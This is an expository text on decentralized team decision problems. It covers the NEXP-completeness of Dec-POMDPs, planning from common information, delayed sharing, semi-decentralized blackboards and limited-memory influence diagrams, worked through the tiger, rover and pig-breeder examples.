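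One shortcut is to improve one agent's policy at a time. Nair and colleagues observe that once the second agent's policy is fixed, the first faces an ordinary POMDP, whose hidden state is the tiger's position together with everything the second agent has heard. Dynamic programming can then find the first agent's best reply without trying each policy in turn. On a desktop computer of the time, this reduced the search for three steps from more than five minutes to almost no time. A search for seven steps took 30 seconds.

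The result is person-by-person optimal but not always team-optimal. In one experiment, Nair and colleagues removed the penalty of 50 for both agents opening the right-hand door and finding the tiger. Always opening that door together then earns an average of 10 per step, or 20 over two steps. If both agents listen twice, they earn −4, but neither can do better by changing its policy alone, because an agent that opens a door while its partner listens still risks −101. The search sometimes stopped at an inferior joint policy, though restarting it from random policies led to the best one.

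### The theorem of Bernstein and colleagues

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved a limit on how far faster computers or better algorithms can overcome the large numbers. They show that, for teams of two or more members and horizons shorter than the number of states, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least $K$.

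NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time, even if finding the proof takes longer. Here the proof is a joint policy, written as an exponentially long table with one entry for each possible history. The question belongs to NEXP because a computer can calculate the policy's expected reward in exponential time. "Complete" means that the question is also as hard as any in the class, because a computer can efficiently translate every other NEXP question into it.

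Complexity theorists have proved that some NEXP questions have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the Dec-POMDP question has none either. This result is stronger than the NP-hardness of one-step team problems, which rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ. Most researchers expect that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, but nobody has proved it. If it is larger, Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time to solve in the worst case. Oliehoek and Amato interpret the theorem as implying doubly exponential time, which is what a search through all joint policies takes, but the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time falls between exponential and doubly exponential.

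The corresponding question is P-complete for MDPs, so it can be answered in polynomial time. For POMDPs it is PSPACE-complete, so it can be answered with a polynomial amount of memory, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

When a single agent faces the tiger, its best action after hearing left twice does not depend on what it would have done after hearing right twice. An algorithm can therefore examine one history at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. This doesn't work for a team because, as in the game of bits, the choices for all the possible observations have to be made together. This dependence, rather than the number of policies, explains the difference between a POMDP and a Dec-POMDP, since a single agent facing the tiger also has 14,348,907 policies for four steps.

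### Why separate questioning makes the problem hard

Bernstein and colleagues prove that Dec-POMDPs are as hard as any problem in NEXP by starting from a tiling problem known to be NEXP-complete. It has a square board with $n$ squares on each side, a few types of tile, rules about which types may lie side by side and which one above the other, and a type that must go in one corner. The question is whether any tiling of the whole board obeys the rules. The description can be very short compared with the board, because $n$ is written in binary. The number 1,024 has eleven binary digits, but a board of that width has more than a million squares.

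Now imagine a game in which a referee picks two squares at random, tells each member of a team about one of them, and asks each to name a tile for it. The team loses a point in any of these cases:

- The squares are the same and the tiles differ.
- The squares are neighbours and the tiles break a rule.
- Both squares are the special corner and the tile is the wrong type.

The team can expect to lose nothing if and only if a valid tiling exists. If one exists, the members can agree on it beforehand and never lose. Neither member knows whether the other has the same square, so they can be sure of avoiding the first penalty only if both answer from the same table of squares and tiles. That table is a tiling of the board. If no valid tiling exists, the table breaks a rule somewhere, and the referee will sometimes pick squares that expose the fault.

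A single player who saw both squares could often win even when no tiling exists. For example, suppose a two-by-two board must be filled with tiles of types A and B under three rules: the bottom left tile must be A, tiles side by side must differ, and each column must have an A directly below a B. No tiling satisfies these rules, because the first two put a B in the bottom right corner, where the third requires an A. But a player who saw both squares would never lose, because for any two neighbours they could answer A and B in the order the rules require. Bernstein and colleagues relate their result to earlier work on interactive proofs, in which complexity jumps in a similar way when a verifier questions two provers instead of one.

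The game must still be encoded as a Dec-POMDP of reasonable size. With 1,024 squares on each side, there are about a trillion pairs of squares, far too many to list as separate states. The process therefore reveals each square bit by bit and stores only one randomly chosen bit, so the members have to remember their squares themselves. After they name their tiles, they repeat the coordinates bit by bit, and a small automaton determines whether the two squares are equal or adjacent. A member who reports a false coordinate risks a penalty, because it does not know which of its bits the process has stored. The game takes $4\log_2 n + 4$ steps, or 44 for this board.

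Bernstein and colleagues also arrange the game so that the two members' observations together always reveal the full state. A Dec-POMDP with this property is called a Dec-MDP. They do this by showing each member the bit that the process has kept from the other's square. If this bit differs from the corresponding bit of its own square, the member knows that the squares differ. If the bits match, the member still has to answer from the common table, and these cases are enough for the proof. The problem is therefore just as hard when the team as a whole knows the full state, because the difficulty comes from dividing the information among the members.

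Oliehoek and Amato report a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that finding a joint policy whose expected reward is within a given $\varepsilon$ of the best is also NEXP-complete. The tiling game suggests why. If all the penalties are multiplied by a large enough number, even one wrong tile on the board lowers the expected reward by more than $2\varepsilon$, so a nearly optimal joint policy would show whether a valid tiling exists. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case, because none can even for single-agent POMDPs.

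### Easier cases

These theorems concern the worst case, and many real teams have structure that makes the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) look for such structure in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*. In their main example, two rovers have to meet on a grid. Each rover always knows its own position but can't see the other, and its movements may fail at random.

The rovers' transitions and observations are independent, because neither rover's position or actions affect where the other ends up or what it sees. A rover's past route therefore reveals nothing about its partner, and nothing useful about its own future beyond its present position. Its policy needs only one entry for each position and step. With nine positions and ten steps, that is 82 entries, while a policy based on the full history could need up to 436 million. A computer can write down and check the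 shorter policy in polynomial time, so the problem's complexity falls from NEXP to NP.

The problem remains NP-complete because the reward still depends on both rovers, so the best route for one depends on where the other is likely to go. The one-step problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis is already hard for the same reason.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the rovers have a single meeting point, every move carries the same penalty and there are no other rewards. Each rover can then ignore the other and minimize its own expected travel time. With several possible meeting points, a rover that has been unlucky might prefer to switch to a closer one, but its partner would not know. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if switching would never help.

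Some other restrictions also help. If nobody observes anything, each member's policy is just a fixed list of actions, so the problem is in NP. If the rewards are independent as well as the transitions and observations, a Dec-MDP splits into a separate MDP for each member. The main cases with a finite horizon are:

| Problem | What a decision may have to depend on | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Current state and step | P-complete |
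| POMDP | Belief and step | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP or Dec-MDP | Member's full history | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | Member's own local state and step | NP-complete |
| The same with a single goal and equal costs | Member's own local state and step | P-complete |
| Dec-POMDP without observations | Step | NP-complete |

Small departures from these conditions can bring back the full difficulty. A shared goal does not help without independence, because the tiling game can have a goal that the team reaches only by giving consistent answers. Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, prove that independent rewards alone do not help either, because one member's actions can still change another's situation. They also consider members who are independent except for certain events, such as when one can't complete a task until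 the other has prepared it. If the number of such dependencies grows in proportion to the number of states, the problem is again NEXP-complete. They find an easier case only when the number grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of states.

Free, instant and reliable communication can remove the difficulty. Spaan and colleagues note that members who share every observation can all keep the same belief and choose the joint action that a single decision-maker would. The team then faces a POMDP, or an MDP if the shared observations reveal the state, although the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of members.

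This guarantee no longer holds if sending a message reduces the team's reward. If the penalty is larger than any benefit a message could bring, the members will stay silent and face the original problem. Goldman and Zilberstein accordingly find that the option of sending messages with a penalty does not make any of their classes easier in the worst case. Teams that share observations after a delay lie between these extremes, and can base part of their planning on the history that all members already know.

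## Planning from common information

Agents with different histories can't all hold the same belief, which is why a Dec-POMDP is harder than a POMDP. But many teams have some information in common, such as readings from a shared sensor or reports that arrive late. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to turn the team's problem into a POMDP with one imaginary decision-maker who sees only this common information, so that dynamic programming can be used.

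### One shared bit

Suppose two members each see a private bit, both see a third bit, and each then chooses one of two actions. A policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits a member can see, so each member has $2^4 = 16$ policies and the team has $16^2 = 256$ joint policies.

Both members know the shared bit when they act, so they can plan separately for each of its values. For a given value, each member needs only a prescription, a rule that maps its private information to an action. Each member has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. Comparing the 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit takes 32 evaluations instead of 256.

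The expected payoff is a sum of two terms, one for each value of the shared bit, and the members' choices for one value don't affect the term for the other. Private bits don't allow this division, for the same reason as in the game of bits.

### The coordinator's problem

For a team that acts repeatedly, the method goes as follows:

1. Split what each member knows at step $t$ into the common information $c_t$, which every member has, and the member's private information $p_{i,t}$.
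2. Imagine a coordinator who sees $c_t$ but nobody's private information.
3. Let the coordinator choose a prescription $\Gamma_{i,t}$ for each member, who then takes the action $a_{i,t} = \Gamma_{i,t}(p_{i,t})$.
4. Solve the coordinator's problem as a POMDP.
5. Turn the solution into a policy for each member.

In the coordinator's POMDP, an "action" is a joint prescription and an "observation" is whatever has just become common. The hidden state consists of the original state and everyone's private information. Together with the prescriptions, it determines the members' actions, so the probabilities of what happens next depend on nothing earlier. The coordinator's belief is

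$$\pi_t(s,p) = \Pr(s_t = s,\; p_t = p \mid c_t, \Gamma_1, \dots, \Gamma_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ lists the private information of all members. The best prescriptions come from working backwards from $V_h = 0$:

$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\Gamma}\; E\big[R(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(\pi_{t+1}) \mid \pi_t = \pi,\ \Gamma_t = \Gamma\big].$$

The coordinator can do exactly as well as the team. A member's policy is a function of $c_t$ and $p_{i,t}$, so fixing $c_t$ gives a prescription the coordinator could issue. Conversely, a member can follow any coordinator strategy by working out its prescription for the current $c_t$ and applying it to $p_{i,t}$. The actions are the same in both cases, so the expected reward is too.

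The common information must never shrink, because a coordinator that forgot any of it could no longer update its belief. Members may forget private information as long as a rule fixed in advance determines what they keep.

### Why nobody has to play the coordinator

The coordinator sees only what every member sees, so each member can do the coordinator's calculation. *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2011) shows this for two controllers. At the first step, both know $c_1$ and the agreed strategy, so each can work out the prescriptions for both. At the second step, they know $c_2$ and the earlier prescriptions, so they can work out the next pair, and so on. Each then carries out only its own prescription. They need no communication beyond what the model already includes, but they must break ties in the same way.

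A member usually has a better estimate of the state than the coordinator, because it also has private information, but its partner can't reproduce that estimate. The belief based on common information is less precise but the same for everyone. A member using this belief still can't tell what its partner will do, but it knows which rule the partner will apply.

### Hearing about the tiger one step late

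Suppose the two agents in the tiger problem have a radio that tells each agent what the other heard and did, with a one-step delay. An agent's only private information is then the latest sound it heard. A prescription assigns one of three actions to "left" and one to "right", so each agent has $3^2 = 9$ prescriptions and the team has 81 joint prescriptions. This number is the same at every step except the first, when the agents have heard nothing.

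Take the three-step problem and suppose the agents have listened twice. At the third step they both know the first pair of sounds. If both of these sounds came from the left, the common belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97. Some of the 81 joint prescriptions then have these expected rewards:

| Prescription for both agents | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Open the right door, whatever the latest sound | 17.89 |
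| Open the right door after "left", listen after "right" | 15.34 |
| Listen, whatever the latest sound | −2.00 |
| Open the door opposite the latest sound | −12.18 |

The first is the best of all 81, so the agents should ignore what they have just heard. This holds even for an agent whose latest sound came from the right. Its belief that the tiger is on the left has fallen to 0.85, but it knows that its partner will open the right door regardless. Opening that door too has an expected reward of 9.5, compared with −7.5 for listening.

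If the first two sounds disagree, the common belief is 0.5 and both agents should listen. They should also listen at the second step, when they have nothing in common yet. The expected total is

$$-2 - 2 + 0.745 \times 17.89 + 0.255 \times (-2) \approx 8.82.$$

This value lies between the 5.19 that the agents can expect without a radio and the 13.02 of a centralized controller. The calculation is also much shorter than searching through policies. A policy for the third step alone assigns an action to each of eight combinations of shared and private sounds, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ policies per agent and about 43 million joint policies. The coordinator compares 81 joint prescriptions for each of four pairs of shared sounds, or 324 in all.

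### Witsenhausen's assertion about delayed sharing

In 1971 Witsenhausen introduced teams whose members learn everything the others observed and did, but only $n$ steps later. The shared record grows with time, so a fixed-size summary would help. Witsenhausen asserted, without proof, that members can perform just as well if they replace the record with the probability distribution of the state when the record ends. That distribution is convenient because it doesn't depend on the members' policies.

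In 1978 Varaiya and Walrand proved that the assertion is true for a delay of one step and false for longer delays. A three-step problem with a delay of two steps shows how the assertion can fail. Two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability.

- At the first step, member 1 sees $x_1$ and member 2 sees $x_2$. The state then keeps only their sum, $S = x_1 + x_2$.
- At the second step, member 2, who still knows only $x_2$, chooses a correction $u$.
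- At the third step, member 1 sees $S$ but not $u$, and chooses a further correction $v$.

The team's loss is $(S - u - v)^2 + v^2$. By the third step both original numbers are on the shared record. The best plan is for member 2 to choose $u = x_2$, which leaves $x_1$. Member 1 reads $x_2$ from the record, deduces $u$, and chooses $v = x_1/2$. The loss is always 0.5.

Under Witsenhausen's rule, member 1 would keep only the distribution of the state after the first step, which amounts to knowing $S$. When $S$ is zero, member 1 can't tell whether $x_2$ was 1 or −1, and so can't deduce $u$. The team's best choice is then $u = \tfrac{2}{3}x_2$, with an expected cost of 0.67. The original numbers no longer affect the state, but member 1 needs them to work out what its partner did. With a delay of one step, $u$ would already have been shared.

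Kurtaran proposed a different summary for longer delays. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis found that Kurtaran's proof covered only the last step, and they could neither complete it nor find a counterexample. In their 2011 paper, they proved that two other summaries suffice. The first is the coordinator's belief about the state and the members' unshared information. The second is Witsenhausen's distribution together with the parts of the last $n-1$ steps' policies that the record has not yet settled. In the example, the added part is member 2's rule with $x_2$ filled in, which gives $u$.

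Whether the best policies are linear also depends on the length of the delay. With a delay of one step, the information is partially nested, so the best policies in an LQG problem are linear. With a longer delay, a member may see the effect of another's action before learning what the other knew, which makes signalling possible. Telsang and colleagues still describe extending static team theory to arbitrary delays as a challenge, and cite Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample as a reason.

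Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, claims a stronger simplification for teams with nonclassical information, including delayed sharing. A "manager" with everyone's data chooses actions instead of prescriptions, and the paper claims that each member can arrive at the manager's solution alone. The tiger problem shows that this can't be true in general. With two steps and a delay of one, a manager who heard all the sounds could expect a total of 10.82, but the agents can expect at most −4 because the reports reach them too late to improve it.

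### From full sharing to none

If all information is common, a prescription has no private observation to depend on, so it is just an action. The coordinator's belief is then the ordinary belief about the state, and the method reduces to centralized planning.

If no information is common, the coordinator observes nothing and can only decide in advance which prescriptions to issue at each step. Together, these prescriptions make up a joint policy. Witsenhausen described this kind of planning in 1973, from the viewpoint of a designer who fixes everything before the team starts. The old difficulty returns because each prescription has to cover every private history.

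Delays fill in the range between these limits. In the tiger problem, an agent with a delay of $k$ steps has up to $2^k$ possible private histories:

| Delay | Prescriptions per agent | Joint prescriptions at each step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| 1 step | 9 | 81 |
| 2 steps | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 steps | 6,561 | about 43 million |
| Never shared | keeps growing | keeps growing |

A member with $A$ actions and $P$ possible pieces of private information has $A^P$ prescriptions. Garrido-Merchán calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) that three agents, each with four actions and eight private observations, have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ joint prescriptions for a single step. The method is therefore practical mainly when most of what the agents observe is public.

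Some applications limit the number of prescriptions or avoid listing them. The Bayesian action decoder, a learning method for cooperative games, uses a neural network to compute prescriptions from the public belief. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) uses prescriptions that set each shop's order quantity for each level of demand it might see, but solving the problem exactly is still difficult. Linear-quadratic team problems can be easier to solve. In *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026), the common belief is Gaussian and its covariance depends only on the messages sent, so the coordinator can track a mean and a list of messages.

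The same idea works in two-player zero-sum games. In Garrido-Merchán's example from Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the first player always checks with a jack or queen and checks two times in three with a king. After a check, the probabilities that this player holds the jack, queen or king are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. A different strategy would give different probabilities after the same move. The game-playing programs ReBeL and Student of Games therefore evaluate a position by its public beliefs as well as its public history.

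### Central planning for separate execution

When the members have no common information, the coordinator's belief gives the probability of each combination of a state and one history per member. Researchers on Dec-POMDPs call this an occupancy state. After both agents have listened for the tiger once, it has eight entries. With the tiger on the left, the entries are 0.361 for both hearing it on the left, 0.064 for each of the two cases where they hear it on different sides, and 0.011 for both hearing it on the right. The four entries with the tiger on the right mirror these.

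Because the coordinator receives no observations, the current occupancy state and the next joint prescription determine the next occupancy state. Dibangoye and colleagues used this to turn a Dec-POMDP into a deterministic MDP whose states are probability distributions. They also proved that the best expected future reward is a piecewise linear, convex function of the occupancy state. POMDPs have the same property, so approximation methods developed for POMDPs carry over to Dec-POMDPs.

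The planner works out all the policies together before the agents start, and each agent then needs only its own policy and history to act. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that the planner can also choose the agents' rules one after another without losing optimality, even though the agents will act at the same time. In the tiger problem with delayed reports, this would replace one choice among 81 joint prescriptions with two successive choices among 9. An exhaustive search would still cover all 81 combinations, but each planning operation would take less computation.

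The occupancy state can be enormous. After each agent has heard ten sounds, the tiger problem has more than two million combinations of a tiger position and two histories. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) proves that the planner needs only the probability of each state if transitions and observations are independent, as they are for Goldman and Zilberstein's rovers. For two rovers with nine positions each, that is 81 probabilities, however long they travel.

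### A blackboard that agents reach at random times

Nayyar and colleagues assume that a fixed protocol determines what enters the shared memory. In practice, a radio link may fail or work only in certain places. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) gives agents a shared memory, or blackboard, that they reach at random times. The chance of reaching it can depend on the state and the agents' actions. Agents that reach it pool their histories and follow a joint policy, while the others rely on their own memories.

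The team faces a centralized POMDP if every agent always reaches the blackboard, and a Dec-POMDP if no agent ever does. Al-Husseini and colleagues also show that the model covers fixed delays and messages with a cost.

In their version of the tiger problem, two agents have a 75% chance of sharing their histories when both listen. With the same rewards and hearing accuracy as before and two steps left, both agents should listen first. If they then share their histories, they can act as a centralized controller would. Otherwise, they should listen again. Their expected total reward is 7.11, compared with −4 if they never share and 10.82 if they always do.

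An action can now be worthwhile because it gives the agents a chance to communicate. Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the best expected totals for several problems:

| Problem | Steps | Never share | Sometimes share | Always share | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 100% |
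| Mars rovers, sharing near survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
| Mars rovers, sharing near drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | more than 99% |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

The two rows for Mars rovers differ only in where the rovers can share information. One rover can survey a site alone, but drilling takes both at the same time, so sharing near a drill site is possible exactly where the rovers have to coordinate. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship have to pick up a patient together and deliver the patient to a hospital. They can share information only in a few situations in which one has arrived and the other is one move away, but they do nearly as well as they would with constant contact.

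Occasional sharing can also make planning faster, because agents that have pooled their histories can plan from a single belief. For ten steps of the tiger problem, the solver took 271 seconds when the agents never shared and less than one second when they sometimes did. But the semi-decentralized problem is still NEXP-complete, and sharing sometimes makes it slower to solve. For six steps of the Mars problem, sharing near survey sites raised the solution time from 4 seconds to 143, with no gain in expected reward.

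## A forgetful person as a team in limited-memory influence diagrams

Planning from common information replaces a team with one imaginary decision-maker. One can also do the reverse, replacing a forgetful person with a team that has one member for each decision. Game theorists have used both descriptions since the 1940s. Limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) turn the second into a practical way to draw and solve decision problems.

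### Bridge partners and an absent-minded driver

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated bridge as a game between two players, each acting through two partners who can't see each other's cards. Each player therefore knows one hand when the first partner bids and a different hand when the second does, like someone who keeps forgetting and remembering. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) found that some restrictions suggested by bridge bidding make games with such forgetful players solvable in polynomial time.

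Harold Kuhn introduced the general distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. In one of his examples, the first player consists of two agents, the Dealer and the Partner. The Dealer and an opponent each get one card and are equally likely to get the higher one. Whoever has the higher card wins a dollar from the other and decides whether to stop or continue. If the game continues, the Partner, who has not seen the cards, decides whether the Dealer keeps the card or swaps it with the opponent's. Whoever then has the higher card wins another dollar.

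The two agents can plan for the Dealer to stop and the Partner to swap, or for the Dealer to continue and the Partner to keep. If they toss a coin beforehand to choose between these plans, they win 25 cents on average, whatever the opponent does. If each agent randomizes separately, they can't guarantee an average above zero, because the opponent can continue if the Partner keeps more often than swaps, and stop otherwise. To use the coin toss, one forgetful person playing both roles would have to remember how the coin landed but forget the card.

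A team without an opponent doesn't need the coin. The expected payoff from flipping it is an average over the plans it could lead to, so at least one of those plans does at least as well as that average.

In 1957, John Isbell described a forgetful decision-maker as an organization of agents who have the same interests and act at different times, as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) recount in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The organization may "forget" because its agents have trouble communicating or because it has to keep their instructions simple. Isbell also proved that there is always an optimal deterministic strategy unless the person is absent-minded, which means they cannot tell whether they have already faced the same decision.

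Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate absent-mindedness with a driver who has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember having passed one. A driver who always continues gets 1, and one who always exits gets 0. Continuing with probability $p$ at each exit has an expected payoff of

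$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3.

A team of two could get a payoff of 4 if the first member continued and the second exited. An absent-minded person is therefore a team whose members must all follow the same policy.

The driver may also want to change the plan on reaching an exit. Under the optimal plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so an exit the driver comes to is the first with probability 0.6. With this belief, a driver who could choose a new $p$ for both exits would prefer 1/3. But if the driver treats the policy at the other exit as fixed, continuing and exiting both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to deviate. Piccione and Rubinstein show that an optimal plan never gives a reason to deviate when the decision maker's separate "selves" act independently in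 this way. This result corresponds to the fact that a team-optimal policy is also person-by-person optimal.

### The pig breeder

Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, introduced LIMIDs with the story of a breeder who keeps pigs for four months and then sells them. A healthy pig is worth 1,000 Danish kroner, and a pig with a certain disease is worth 300. One pig in ten has the disease in the first month. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and the breeder can then have it injected for 100 kroner. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. The injection has these effects:

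| | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy pig is ill the next month | 20% | 10% |
| An ill pig is still ill the next month | 90% | 50% |

In one version of the story, the breeder keeps no records and knows only the pig's age and its latest test result. A policy for one month assigns "treat" or "leave" to each of the two possible results, so there are four policies: never treat, always treat, treat only after a positive test, and treat only after a negative one. For three months there are $4^3 = 64$ strategies.

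In the other version, the breeder remembers all earlier tests and treatments:

| Month | What the breeder knows | Possible cases | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One test | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Two tests and one treatment decision | 8 | $2^8 = 256$ |
| 3 | Three tests and two treatment decisions | 32 | $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion |

That makes $2^{42}$ strategies, or about 4.4 trillion. Many of them differ only in what the breeder would do after a treatment that the same strategy rules out. If the breeder works out past treatments from past tests, 16,384 strategies are enough.

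Without records, the best strategy is to treat no pigs in month 1 and to treat those with a positive test in months 2 and 3. Its expected payoff is 727 kroner. The stated probabilities show why the breeder should wait. With the other months' policies fixed, treating a pig after a positive test brings these benefits before subtracting the 100 kroner for the injection:

| Month | Chance that the pig is ill | Benefit of treating it |
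|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 49 |
| 2 | 75% | 111 |
| 3 | 77% | 232 |

A pig cured in month 1 can fall ill again before the sale, and the breeder will have two more chances to treat a pig that stays ill. The right policy for one month therefore depends on the policies for the others. If the breeder planned to treat every pig in month 3, treating after a positive test in month 2 would bring only 91 kroner, less than the treatment costs.

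With records, the expected payoff rises to 729. The breeder should then treat in month 2 only after two positive tests, and in month 3 after a positive test in either of the last two months. (Lauritzen and Nilsson print a different rule for month 3, which requires a positive test in that month or in both earlier months. With their probabilities that rule gives only 726, so it can't be the optimal one.)

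The same calculation can put a value on other changes to what the breeder knows:

| What the breeder knows | Best deterministic strategy, in kroner |
|---|---|
| Latest test, but not the pig's age | 718 |
| Age only | 721 |
| Age and latest test | 727 |
| Age and all tests and treatments | 729 |
| Age, latest test, and the pig's true health, test and treatment the month before | 732 |

A breeder who doesn't know the pigs' ages is absent-minded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense and has to use the same rule in all three months. A breeder who knows the age but not the test result does better, because they can treat every pig once, in month 3. Full records raise earnings by only about 2 kroner per pig over the best strategy without them, which might not cover the cost of keeping them.

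### The definition, and its translation into team theory

A LIMID is a graph of chance variables, decisions and payoffs in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Each variable has finitely many values. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each chance node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Each payoff node, which Lauritzen and Nilsson call a value node, has a number for every combination of its own parents' values. The parents of a decision are exactly the variables whose values the decision-maker knows and can use.

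A strategy $\gamma$ lists one policy for each decision. If $\gamma_d(x_d \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(d)})$ is the probability of choosing $x_d$ after seeing the parents' values, the expected payoff is

$$J(\gamma) = \sum_x \Big[\prod_r p_r(x_r \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(r)}) \prod_d \gamma_d(x_d \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(d)})\Big] \sum_v U_v(x_{\mathrm{pa}(v)}).$$

The sum runs over all combinations $x$ of values, the products over all chance nodes $r$ and decisions $d$, and the last sum over all value nodes $v$. The bracket gives the probability of $x$ when everyone follows the strategy. This is the expected payoff of a sequential team in different notation:

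| LIMID | Team theory |
|---|---|
| Decision node | Member |
| Parents of the decision node | The member's observation |
| Strategy | Joint policy |
| Sum of the value nodes | Common payoff |
| Global maximum strategy | Team-optimal joint policy |
| Local maximum strategy | Person-by-person optimal joint policy |

A person who decides several times counts as several team members, so a local maximum can have a surprisingly low payoff. Suppose one person chooses A or B twice, with the same payoffs as in the earlier table for two members: 2 for two As, 1 for two Bs and 0 for a mixed pair. The person remembers the first choice but plans to choose B both times, even if the first choice turns out to be A. Switching only the first choice to A lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, and changing only the second policy can't raise it above 1. The plan is therefore a local maximum, even though the person could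 get 2 by changing both policies.

### Two earlier problems as diagrams

Witsenhausen's problem has two decisions. This sketch uses the same symbols as the earlier one with two sensors. The payoff has two parts, which are the costs with a minus sign:

```
   (x0) -------> [u1] -------> <effort>
      \          /
       \        /
         (x1) -------> (y) -------> [u2]
            \                       /
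             \                     /
              <------- error ------->
```

The effort term is $-k^2u_1^2$ and the error term is $-(x_1-u_2)^2$. The only arrow into $u_2$ comes from the noisy reading $y$. Adding arrows from $x_0$ and $u_1$ to $u_2$ would make the information classical and remove the difficulty that makes linear policies suboptimal.

A limited-memory influence diagram can represent Witsenhausen's problem, but the 2001 paper's methods don't apply directly, because they are for variables with finitely many values and Witsenhausen's are real numbers. One would have to round them to a grid. With 100 possible values for each variable, each member has $100^{100}$ deterministic policies. Improving one member's policy while the other's stays fixed is still manageable, since it means comparing 100 actions for each of 100 observations.

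A Dec-POMDP with two agents and two steps has too many arrows for a neat drawing, but a list shows the structure. In the tiger problem the arrows are:

| Node | Parents |
|---|---|
| First action of each agent | None |
| First reward | Tiger's position, both first actions |
| Tiger's new position | Tiger's old position, both first actions |
| Sound that each agent hears | Tiger's new position, both first actions |
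| Second action of agent 1 | Agent 1's first action and sound |
| Second action of agent 2 | Agent 2's first action and sound |
| Second reward | Tiger's new position, both second actions |

The arrow from each agent's first action to its second is unnecessary if the agents don't randomize. If arrows also ran from both sounds to both second actions, the agents could act as a centralized controller. Deleting the arrow from an agent's own sound to its second action would instead represent an agent that forgets what it heard.

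### What the diagrams add

Traditional influence diagrams leave some information arrows implicit in the order of the decisions. LIMIDs draw every such arrow, and Lauritzen and Nilsson give a test for unnecessary ones. An arrow into a decision is unnecessary if the value at its tail gives no further information about the payoffs the decision can affect, once the decision and its other parents are known. For example, last month's test result would be useless to a breeder who knew the pig's true health and treatment in that month. Removing an unnecessary arrow shrinks the policy and never lowers the best payoff. Nilsson and Lauritzen's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams Using LIMIDs* applies the same idea to ordinary influence diagrams, converting them into LIMIDs that keep only the information needed for optimal policies. This saves memory and time even when the decision maker forgets nothing.

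Adding arrows can also help by giving an upper bound on the best payoff, because a better-informed decision-maker can do at least as well as the original one. Lauritzen and Nilsson let the breeder know each pig's true health in the previous month, which is unrealistic but makes the problem easy to solve exactly. The best payoff in that problem is 732 kroner, so the strategy worth 727 is at most 5 kroner below the best one without records.

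The diagrams also allow local computation, which is calculation with a few variables at a time. A breeder who keeps no records can calculate a strategy's effects by updating one number each month, the probability that the pig is ill. This calculation never involves more than three variables together, however many months it covers. If the breeder does keep records, every test and treatment has to appear together in one large cluster. If the pigs were sold in month 12, the last decision would depend on 21 earlier results and choices, and would have $2^{2{,}097{,}152}$ deterministic policies.

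Lauritzen and Nilsson's algorithm, single policy updating, improves one decision's policy at a time and uses these small clusters to find each best reply. They start with a breeder who decides at random whether to treat, which gives an expected payoff of 644. Updating the policy for month 3 raises the payoff to 667, updating month 2 raises it to 690, and updating month 1 raises it to 727. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. With deterministic updates, it always reaches a local maximum in finitely many rounds.

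### Local maxima that are global

The pig problem without records has only one deterministic local maximum, so the algorithm finds the best strategy. In general, a local maximum is not guaranteed to be the best strategy. Radner's theorem guarantees that it is for static teams with smooth, concave payoffs. Lauritzen and Nilsson's guarantee instead depends on the diagram's arrows and places no condition on the payoffs.

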